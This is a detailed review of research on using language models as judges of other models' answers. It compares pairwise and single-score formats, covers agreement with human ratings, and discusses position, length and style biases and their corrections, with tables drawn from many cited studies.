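In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers usually validate judges under conditions quite different from model development, where the competing systems are closer in capability. Gao and colleagues tested the effect of closeness by gradually removing the pairs of models with the largest differences in Chatbot Arena ratings. All the pairs they used had clearly different human ratings, so uncertainty in the human ranking can't explain much of the result.

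Agreement with the human order fell in every setting. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's questions, Kendall's correlation dropped by about 0.25 when the remaining pairs of models differed by no more than roughly 40 rating points. A gap of 40 points means people prefer the higher-rated model in about 56% of votes, ignoring ties.

The *WildBench* scores and comparisons also disagree more often among strong models. They put 18% of pairs (8 of 45) in opposite orders among the ten listed models with the best comparison results, compared with 8% of pairs among all 29 models.

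Remeli and Hardt's main analysis left out models within one percentage point of another model's accuracy, which made the rankings easier to recover. When they put these models back for the school mathematics benchmark, the number rose from 27 to 41, and the correlation from comparisons fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. But most pairs in the larger set still contain models that differ widely in accuracy, so the small drop doesn't show that the judge could order the near-equal ones.

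Brocai and Becker's argument that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking also applies mainly to models that differ widely in quality. They simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs but erred on different pairs. Judges that made more of their errors on pairs with a large difference in quality produced worse rankings. In their tests on school texts and essays, the accuracy of a judge's ranking correlated at 0.90 with its consistency on widely separated pairs and at 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs.

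More recent results are also less encouraging than the correlations above 0.9 from 2024. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five judges compare answers from nine models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with a vote from one user. The verdicts covered 33 pairs of models, and the human votes showed no statistically clear winner for 10 of them. People preferred one model by at least 60% to 40% in 23 pairs. The last column below counts how many of these 23 were pairs where samples of up to 100 of the judge's verdicts didn't reliably favour the model people preferred.

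| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall correlation with human ranking | Human preference not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 of 23 |

Haiku's results show how averaging can help. Its agreement with single votes was poor, but 25 of its verdicts recovered people's preference for 22 of the 23 pairs. With human votes, eight of the pairs took at least 50 votes each. For Luna, Opus and Sonnet, some failures were on pairs where the judge's overall preference was close to even or opposite to people's, so more verdicts would not necessarily help.

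Opus and Sonnet are larger models than Haiku, so a stronger judge doesn't always produce a ranking closer to the human one. The votes measure what users liked, so the Opus and Sonnet rankings aren't necessarily less correct. With only nine models, the difference between correlations of 0.89 and 0.67 comes from just 4 of the 36 possible pairs, and Han and Kim found that random disagreement could produce correlations like those of all five judges. Opus and Sonnet also favoured models from Anthropic, their own developer, more than the voters did, which is clearer evidence of bias.

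Agreement can be even lower on specialised tasks. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, found that judges' rankings typically had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and that changing the judge often reordered the models.

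## Which format is closer to human judgement?

Pairwise verdicts usually match human preferences more often than single-answer scores do, mainly because scores produce so many ties. When the scores favour one answer, people agree with them about as often as they agree with a pairwise verdict. In two small tests of choosing the best of four answers, however, scoring did better.

### GPT-4 and people in 2023

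Zheng and colleagues had people compare pairs of MT-Bench answers, then measured how often GPT-4 agreed with their votes in each format. They converted GPT-4's single-answer scores into wins and ties so that they could be compared with the votes. On the first turn, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time in both formats. With ties counted, it agreed 60% of the time when scoring single answers and 66% when comparing pairs. Two people agreed with each other 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them.

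GPT-4 and the human vote both produced a winner less often when GPT-4 scored answers singly (739 of 1,280 cases, or 58%) than when it compared them in pairs (859 of 1,343, or 64%).

| Outcome, first turn | Scores and people | Comparisons and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 49% | 54% | 54% |
| Opposite winners | 9% | 10% | 13% |
| Tie in both | 11% | 12% | 9% |
| Winner in one, tie in the other | 31% | 24% | 24% |

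GPT-4's single-answer scores contradicted human preferences no more often than its pairwise comparisons did, but there were more cases where one side preferred an answer and the other called a tie. The human raters were also instructed to use the tie button sparingly, which lowers the measured agreement of any method that often produces ties.

The second turn gave almost the same results. In Chatbot Arena, GPT-4's pairwise judgements agreed with human judgements slightly more often than its single-answer scores did, even without ties (87% against 85%). With ties, agreement was 64% against 60%. The human judges all compared answers side by side, as the pairwise judge did, so the study can't show how well GPT-4's scores would match scores that people gave to single answers.

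Without ties, GPT-4's 85% agreement is higher than the 81% between two people but lower than the 90% between the majority vote and individual votes. With ties, the majority vote agreed with individual votes 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement was lower than the majority vote's in both cases, whether it compared pairs or graded single answers.

Preferences derived from newer judges' scores can match human preferences well. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which tests a training method for AI caregivers, they matched the human majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs, with ties counted. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.78 for one of the easier match-ups. The 81.3% isn't directly comparable with the 60% from 2023, because a majority is less noisy than a single vote. The analysis also included no pairwise judge, so it doesn't compare the two formats.

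### Do tied scores hide real differences?

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, by Eddie Landesberg, found that GPT-5 often gave answers tied scores but almost always picked a winner when it compared them directly. The paper also measured how often those winners were the better answers. The main test covered 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions with four answers each. Three came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them written under different instructions, and the fourth came from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 at temperature 0, and each answer also had a reference label between 0 and 1.

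GPT-5's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Some questions had better answers than others across the board, and the scores and labels partly agreed on which ones. These differences between questions account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation has two parts:

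overall correlation = between-question correlation × √(0.74 × 0.81) + within-question correlation × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The within-question correlation is 0.27, so the second part contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The other 0.41 or so doesn't help someone choose between two answers to the same question.

Landesberg measures success at that choice by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

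recovery = (average label of the judge's picks − average label of random picks) ÷ (average label of the best answers − average label of random picks)

Suppose two answers have labels of 0.9 and 0.7. A random pick averages 0.8. A judge that picks the better answer 75% of the time averages 0.85, a gain of 0.05 out of a possible 0.1, so its recovery is 50%.

GPT-5 then judged 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats.

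| Measure | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Picked the better answer, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Picked the better answer, ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. The scores tied in 3,662 pairs where the labels favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

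Both recovery figures match twice the accuracy in the third row, minus one. Recovery works out this way when every pair has the same gap in quality, so the calculation seems to have counted errors on small and large gaps equally. The comparisons were 66.3% accurate on small gaps and 94.1% accurate on large ones, so accounting for gap size would probably raise their recovery.

The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy controls, each with one deliberately unhelpful answer. If both methods got all 500 right, recovery on the other 6,500 pairs would be about 15% for scores and 58% for comparisons. The controls therefore raise the results for both methods but don't account for the gap between them. In the main test, adding unhelpful answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling good answers apart.

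These results may not measure closeness to human judgement. Landesberg took the labels as given from an earlier data release and calls them proxies for true quality. A remark in the appendix implies that people produced them, but the description of the data does not confirm this. On a sample of 500 questions, GPT-5.2's scores correlated with the labels at 0.87, which would be unusually high if the labels were human opinions of chat answers. The correlations for the other four judges ranged from 0.31 to 0.59.

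### Choosing among four answers

Developers often generate several answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. With four answers per question, selecting by GPT-5's scores found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. It achieved 21.0% of the improvement in answer quality that always choosing the best answer would have given over choosing at random. In a sample of 500 questions, at least two answers tied for the top score 99% of the time, so the final choice was nearly always partly random.

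The evidence for pairwise comparisons is mixed. On 3,741 questions, ranking the answers by their pairwise results raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these questions had all six comparisons between their four answers. Landesberg also ran a stricter test in which every question had all six.

| Judge | Questions | Recovery from scores | Recovery from all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
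| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Scoring did better with both judges and used less than half the tokens. But the samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above the 21.0% in the main test that either the 40 questions or something else in the set-up must have been unusual. Recovery also varies greatly between datasets, with scores alone reaching 86.7% on 300 questions from RewardBench 2, another test with four answers per question. A developer who wants to pick the best of four answers should therefore test both formats on that task, because a good result on pairs may not carry over.

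### Judging whether an answer is correct

Expert labels of correctness are a clearer standard than overall preference. Krumdick and colleagues collected such labels for VERDICTS, a set of 1,200 answers from six models. Of these, 960 respond to business and finance questions that professionals wrote for the study, and 240 respond to mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three people marked each answer against a correct solution. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict, which left 1,036 answers for single grading and 604 pairs for pairwise comparison.

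In single grading, five judges marked each answer as correct or incorrect, a much coarser scale than 1–10. In the pairwise task, they had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which only one was correct. The table shows agreement with the experts (kappa), separately for questions that the judge had and hadn't answered correctly itself.

| Judge | Its own answer | Single, no reference | Single, expert reference | Pairs, no reference | Pairs, expert reference |
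|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, the judge agreed with the experts much less on questions it couldn't answer, in either format. An expert reference removed most of this drop. In single grading, Qwen2.5 7B with a reference agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one.

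Kappa is higher for pairs in every row, but the pairwise task is easier. Suppose, in the measurement model, that correct answers are 1.68 points better than incorrect ones and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1 point for each answer. With the pass mark halfway between correct and incorrect answers, the judge marks Φ(1.68 ÷ 2) = 80% of single answers correctly. In a pair, it picks the correct answer Φ(1.68 ÷ √2) = 88% of the time. If half the answers are correct, kappa is 0.60 for single answers and 0.77 for pairs, although the judge assesses each answer equally well in both tasks.

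Llama's kappas on questions it had answered correctly, 0.61 for single answers and 0.79 for pairs, are close to this prediction. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 for single answers, so about 0.61 would be expected for pairs, but it reached 0.78. A badly placed pass mark could explain the difference, since it causes errors in single grading but not in comparisons. Krumdick and colleagues warn that their results don't show which format is better. Landesberg's test of pairs is fairer in this respect, because both formats had to choose between the same two answers.

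### Why the reference answer must be correct

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own expert-verified answer, and 0.69 with an answer written by an expert. The margins of error for 0.61 and 0.69 overlap, so having experts check a model's answers may be nearly as good as having them write new ones.

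With a deliberately wrong reference, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the result with no reference. The 15 faulty references in MT-Bench's original files may therefore be worse than no reference.

A judge's unchecked answer is also a poor reference for the questions where the judge most needs help. When GPT-4o received its own wrong answers as references, its kappa on pairs fell from 0.30 to 0.16.

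### How much agreement varies between tasks

Judges assess more than correctness. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. The study shows how much the agreement between model scores and human ratings varies by task, but it doesn't compare scoring with pairwise judgement. The table gives Spearman correlations for GPT-4o. The last column shows how closely one person's ratings matched everyone's combined ratings, where the researchers could estimate this.

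| What was rated | GPT-4o and people | One person and the combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in school mathematics | 0.82 | |
| Generated recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Everyday dialogue (Dailydialog) | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Conversation on set topics (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Conversation in a set persona (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.61 |

People agreed with each other about as well on persona chats as on news summaries, so disagreement among people doesn't explain the weakest results. GPT-4o did worst on safety. On one set of chatbot conversations, its kappa with people was −0.24, meaning it agreed with them less often than expected by chance. The researchers replaced unusable replies with random ratings, but this would push kappa towards zero, so it can't explain a clearly negative value.

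The models agreed more with non-experts' ratings than with experts', and they agreed more with human ratings when the text was written by people rather than by models. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts, like the models, may rely more on surface features. The groups of datasets also contain different tasks, which could explain part of both differences.

Small judges may gain far more from comparisons on some tasks. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites work by Shibata and Miyamura on essays by learners of English. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, comparisons reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.633 with human marks, and direct scoring reached 0.021. This kappa penalises large errors more than small ones and, like the absolute-agreement ICC, falls when a judge is too strict or too lenient. Comparisons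 give only an order, so they have to be converted into marks, and the conversion may have corrected for strictness or leniency that still lowered the kappa for direct scoring.

### When people disagree with one another

GPT-4o's result on recipes is another case of a judge agreeing with a group more closely than a typical member does. The speaking-assessment paper shows how large this effect can be. The correlation between two raters of the same recordings was only 0.371, but the average of all the ratings was very reliable, at 0.979. The expected correlation between one rater and a reliable average is

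√(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60

The typical person's scores had a measured correlation of 0.62 with the average. A perfect judge could reach √0.979, or about 0.99, so a judge at 0.70 does better than the typical person but still has much room for improvement.

People also disagree about correctness. In VERDICTS, all three annotators gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers, although each had a reference solution and instructions to mark strictly. Preferences can change after a vote. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was right, because a persuasive explanation can also change a correct vote.

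Some disagreement may come from how people weigh different qualities. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people agreed more often on selected attributes of the answers than on which answer was better overall, though the test covered only 23 selected cases. When 19 judge models read each case once, their agreement was 76.7% on overall preference, 76.5% on all 87 attributes, and 81.0% on 20 attributes that the researchers had picked partly for consistency.

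Agreement depends on the raters and the answers, so one study's agreement rate is a poor standard for another. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests personalised emotional support, still uses the 63% and 81% from MT-Bench as its reference. Those figures come from mostly graduate students judging six models from 2023, and people might agree more or less about emotional support. But new human ratings are expensive. Feng and colleagues estimate that the 19,500 human verdicts needed to repeat one of their consistency tests would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days to collect.

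### When several ratings are defensible

Two raters can give different ratings without either being wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a rater finds more than one rating reasonable. For example, a comment may be toxic in one context and harmless in another, but most rating tasks require a single answer.

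Suppose that, for both people and a judge, either "toxic" or "not toxic" is a reasonable rating for the same 40% of comments, and they agree on the only reasonable rating for the rest. If people rate those 40% "not toxic" and the judge rates them "toxic", their ratings match on only 60% of comments, although they agree on which ratings are reasonable for every comment.

If each rater must pick one rating and half pick "toxic", the raters may be split between two firm opinions, or they may all accept both ratings and pick one at random. The choices alone don't show which. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, researchers can recover the full set of acceptable ratings from single choices only if the task tells raters what to do when in doubt. For a yes/no question, adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions meets this condition.

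Using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the researchers selected judges by different measures of agreement with people, then checked how well those judges did on practical work such as filtering out toxic text. Judges selected using single choices did as much as 31% worse than those selected using sets of acceptable ratings. In a preliminary version with eight judges, Mistral Small ranked first at judging toxicity when agreement was measured with sets, but seventh when it was measured with single choices.

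These results rely on assumptions about which other ratings people would have accepted, because the datasets recorded only one choice per rater. The researchers tried a range of assumptions, based on how the judge models behaved. The 31% is the largest loss they found, so it doesn't show how much a typical evaluation would lose.

The same problem can arise on a ten-point scale, where someone who gives a 7 might find an 8 equally reasonable. Counting exact matches then understates agreement, and turning scores into wins can create a preference that the rater doesn't have. A tie option in a pairwise task lets the rater express that doubt. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined tie option for comparisons and a "maybe" option for single judgements. Where neither is practical, they suggest asking raters for every rating they would accept. In their simulations, collecting both a single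 choice and all acceptable ratings for 100 items was enough to adjust the remaining single choices. Judges selected using the adjusted data did almost as well as those selected using complete sets of acceptable ratings.

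## Which format is more easily swayed by order, length and style?

Order mainly affects pairwise comparison, because position bias requires two answers in one prompt. Length and style affect both formats. A confident tone or extra words change pairwise verdicts more often than they change which answer scores higher, but this is partly because scores are too coarse to show a small preference.

### How order changes a verdict

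In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders. The last column comes from a different prompt, which asked for a score for each answer in the pair instead of a verdict.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second | Same result when scoring both answers |
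|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 55.0% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |

GPT-4 was less consistent when it scored two answers together, so using numbers doesn't prevent position bias. Grading each answer alone avoids it, but Xu and colleagues found that the order of the score descriptions can still affect the result. Part of Claude's bias was towards the label "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%, and Claude then favoured the second answer more often than the first.

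Order sways GPT-4's pairwise verdicts more when the two answers are similar. Swapping the order of the answers left its verdict unchanged in 67.5% of cases when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B and 98.8% with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject. It was 86% on mathematics and coding questions but only 36% on the humanities.

Newer judges change their verdicts less often on MT-Bench when the answers are swapped. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, swapped the order of the answers for 16 judges, and the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs. The median was 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set that tests whether judges can recognise correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench. The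 9% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 35% in 2023, because the pairs in the 2026 study came from different models and many were easier to separate.

The study also reports how far the first answer's share of wins departs from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, which gave almost the same verdicts every time it saw the same prompt. The measure seems to include more than the effect of order. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of pairs, which could shift the first answer's share by at most half that, about 3.9 points, but its reported gap is 5.7 points. Ties might explain the difference, since they lower the first answer's share of wins.

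The direction of the bias can also change with the task. On 21 of the 29 chat questions in Yagubyan's test, GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the first answer. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected the result in 329 cases, and in 273 of them it picked the second summary in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 794 of 908 such cases and picked the first summary in both orders only once. Long texts can be especially difficult. In one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs when the order was swapped.

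### What it costs to cancel position bias

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls and doesn't recover all the information lost to position bias. Suppose A is half a point better than B, the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge adds a full point to whichever answer comes first. A then wins 93% of the time when it comes first and 31% when it comes second. If disagreement between the two orders counts as a tie, A wins 29% of pairs, B wins 5%, and two-thirds are ties. Without the bias, A would win 48% and B 10%. In this example, swapping the answers prevents most wrong verdicts but leaves many pairs undecided.

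Putting the answers in random order needs only one call per pair. In the same example, A would win 62% of comparisons, compared with 69% without the bias, so it would still come out ahead over many questions. For a fixed number of calls, this is often the better way to rank models, because it can cover more questions. It is a poor way to decide between two particular answers, since the verdict may depend on which one happened to come first.

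When Zheng and colleagues also added three worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. However, the longer prompt cost four times as much, and GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same.

### Why comparing may draw attention to style

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's preference for the longer or more confident one. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, argue that direct comparison can strengthen this preference. In their example, an interviewer choosing between two research engineers may pick the more fluent speaker over the one with better technical skills, because fluency is easy to compare. A judge comparing two answers may likewise notice differences in length and tone, and pay less attention to whether each answer does what the user asked.

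The tests used 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it, and 1,131 human judgements of ordinary MT-Bench answers. The table shows how often each method matched the human choice. In PRePair, the paper's own method, the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them.

| Judge | LLMBar, scores | LLMBar, comparisons | LLMBar, PRePair | MT-Bench, scores | MT-Bench, comparisons | MT-Bench, PRePair |
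|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.5% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Scoring was more accurate than pairwise comparison on the misleading pairs but less accurate on the ordinary ones. On LLMBar, GPT-3.5's accuracy in pairwise comparisons was well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose the misleading answer more often than not. The difference between the two formats was much smaller for GPT-4o, about six pairs out of 319.

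Ties may explain part of the result on MT-Bench, where judges gave each answer a single score and two answers could score the same. On LLMBar, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which makes ties rare. They used the same weighting on 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench, and pairwise comparison still did better with all four judges (93.9% against 90.2% for GPT-4o).

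Jeong and colleagues read 100 of the judge's explanations that ended in a wrong verdict, and 64 correctly described the weakness of the misleading answer that won. In those cases, the judge gave the weakness too little weight.

### Analysing each answer before comparing

In PRePair, the judge analyses each answer without seeing the other, then compares the two using both analyses. In one LLMBar item, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other lists many uses, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. In an ordinary comparison, GPT-3.5 preferred the list for its breadth. With PRePair, it chose the vacuum cleaner, citing the user's request for one example.

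Analysing the answers separately seems to matter more than the extra writing. When Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the same kind of analysis with both answers in view, it scored 37.6% on LLMBar, against 54.2% with separate analyses. GPT-4o scored 86.2% either way.

PRePair takes three calls to judge a single pair instead of one, but the judge can reuse its analysis of each answer. Comparing 20 models on one question, with each pair shown in one order, takes 190 comparisons, and PRePair adds only 20 analyses.

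*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) independently tested 15 comparison methods with 25 open-weight judges on four datasets and found a smaller benefit from PRePair. It had the highest average accuracy, 67.9%, but plain comparison reached 66.2%. Most of the gain came from LLMBar's misleading pairs, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8%. On summaries written to specific instructions, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.8%. When each method used its best judge, PRePair ranked seventh, one percentage point above plain comparison. PRePair is therefore most useful when the judge is weak and the answers may be misleading.

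### What happens when only the style changes

LLMBar's paired answers differ in content as well as style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, instead changed the style of existing answers. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. They told it not to change facts or correct mistakes. The table shows how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer, averaged over the three styles.

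| Judge | Switched when scoring | Switched when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The averages are about 9% for scores and 35% for comparisons. All four judges are open-weight models, so the test doesn't show how GPT or Claude judges would behave.

The style made little difference, with comparisons switching in 35.5% of cases for assertiveness, 35.2% for elaborate language and 34.9% for flattery. Some of the switches may therefore come from rewriting in general, because o3-mini could have made a weak answer clearer whatever the tone. The experiment had no neutral rewrite to measure this, so the 35% is better read as an upper limit on the effect of these styles.

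A second experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed every rule and only one had the new style, the correct result was a tie. Scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but comparisons did so in only 2% to 7%. The researchers then gave a more assertive tone to answers that broke one, two or three rules. This made the two larger judges' comparisons much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed the accuracy of their scores.

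This is the best evidence that scores can be unaffected by style, because the judges still detected the broken rules. But formatting rules give a judge something definite to check, while an essay's depth is much harder to separate from its tone.

### Are scores robust or only coarse?

A coarse scale can hide a bias without removing it. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to any answer with a confident tone. If two answers are otherwise equal, the confident one always wins a noise-free pairwise comparison. With whole-number scores, it wins only 20% of the time and ties otherwise, because rounding usually removes the 0.2-point difference. Scoring would therefore look five times as robust if robustness were measured by counting switched verdicts. But a model that always sounds confident would still gain 0.2 points on average, because the effects of rounding even out over many answers.

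*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) studied judges that assess recorded speech. Making a recording louder didn't change one judge's scores at all, but that judge preferred the louder version in 59.1% of pairwise comparisons, with ties counted as half.

Coarse scores also hide differences that evaluators want to find. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) varied how strongly a model's answers expressed particular values. Pairwise comparisons detected the change, with win rates of 55% to 65%, but its strength explained less than 3% of the variation in scores from 0 to 10. Landesberg likewise found that GPT-5 usually picked the better answer when it compared answers with tied scores.

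*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pairwise comparisons and scores from detailed checklists could recover a known order of quality. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged them. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for checklist scores. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, which favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time with comparisons and 54.2% with checklist scores. Model judges showed the same pattern. These checklists differ from a single 1–10 score, but the result suggests that the extra preferences found in comparisons are not merely due to distraction.

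### Do the altered answers resemble ordinary ones?

In ordinary answers, detail and confidence often accompany quality, so a judge influenced by them can still be right. LLMBar's misleading pairs and Tripathi and colleagues' rewrites deliberately separate style from quality. They are good tests of whether style can mislead a judge, but they don't show how often it does in normal use.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that resisting misleading answers is a somewhat separate skill from judging ordinary ones. They ranked 375 combinations of judge and method on each dataset. The MT-Bench ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from LLMBar's ordinary pairs, but only 0.63 with the ranking from LLMBar's misleading pairs. The format that does best on misleading answers may therefore not be the best choice for ordinary ones. Answers written to please a judge can raise a model's results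 in either format, so the misleading pairs matter more when developers have a strong incentive to do well on a benchmark.

### Length bias in both formats

Zheng and colleagues tested length bias by padding 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the list items, then put the new versions before the originals, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%.

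Norman and colleagues report that length bias has nearly disappeared in newer judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the pairwise verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprising because longer answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge would show some correlation. They used only one prompt and turned off the judges' reasoning, and they warn against concluding that length bias is solved. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, model judges favoured longer answers by 17.3%, and people did so by 12.9%.

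Single scores also tend to rise with length. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this for every quality its judges rated. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), GPT-4o's empathy scores rose by 0.67 points per 100 words. In the same study, an intervention meant to reduce a model's empathy lowered one of its scores by 0.40 points, but the drop shrank to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for length and prompt.

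None of these correlations proves bias, because a longer answer may deserve a higher score. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation between score and length of 0.71 for human raters and 0.39 for the model on one set of essays. The model therefore relied less than people did on length, or on things that go with length. Zheng and colleagues' padding test is stronger evidence of bias because the extra words added nothing. Ansari and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which long clinical answers still got high scores when the researchers matched them with unrelated questions.

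Style preferences also differ between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style bias from 0.10 to 0.76 on its own measure and warns that this bias could disadvantage models that use less Markdown, the markup for headings and bulleted lists. Length bias varied by model family, so a correction that suits one company's judge may not suit another's.

Researchers can correct for length in either format without running the judge again. For comparisons, Arena-Hard-v2 adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model, as *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes. In its simplest form, this is

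log(P(A wins) ÷ P(B wins)) = strength of A − strength of B + length effect × (length of A − length of B)

For pairwise verdicts, a statistical model estimates the effect of length separately from the strengths of the chat models, and the ranking uses only the strengths. For single scores, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) chooses a reference length, then lowers the scores of longer answers and raises those of shorter ones, so a short answer can score above the normal maximum. Both corrections assume that the link between length and the judge's preference is a bias. If the longer answers really are more complete, the corrections take away credit they deserve.

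## What makes single scores more reliable?

Averaging over a judge's possible scores breaks many of its ties, and grading an answer several times reduces random noise. Neither method changes how severe the judge is or removes errors it makes every time. Clearer rubrics, panels of judges and samples of human ratings can help with these problems, but the evidence for them is more mixed.

### Averaging the possible scores

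Just before a judge writes its score, it has a probability for each score it could give. Suppose these are 60% for an 8 and 40% for a 9. At temperature 0 the judge writes 8, which hides how close it came to a 9. The expected score multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds the results:

expected score = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4

If a second answer has a 90% probability of scoring 8 and a 10% probability of scoring 9, its expected score is 8.1. The usual method gives both answers an 8, so they tie.

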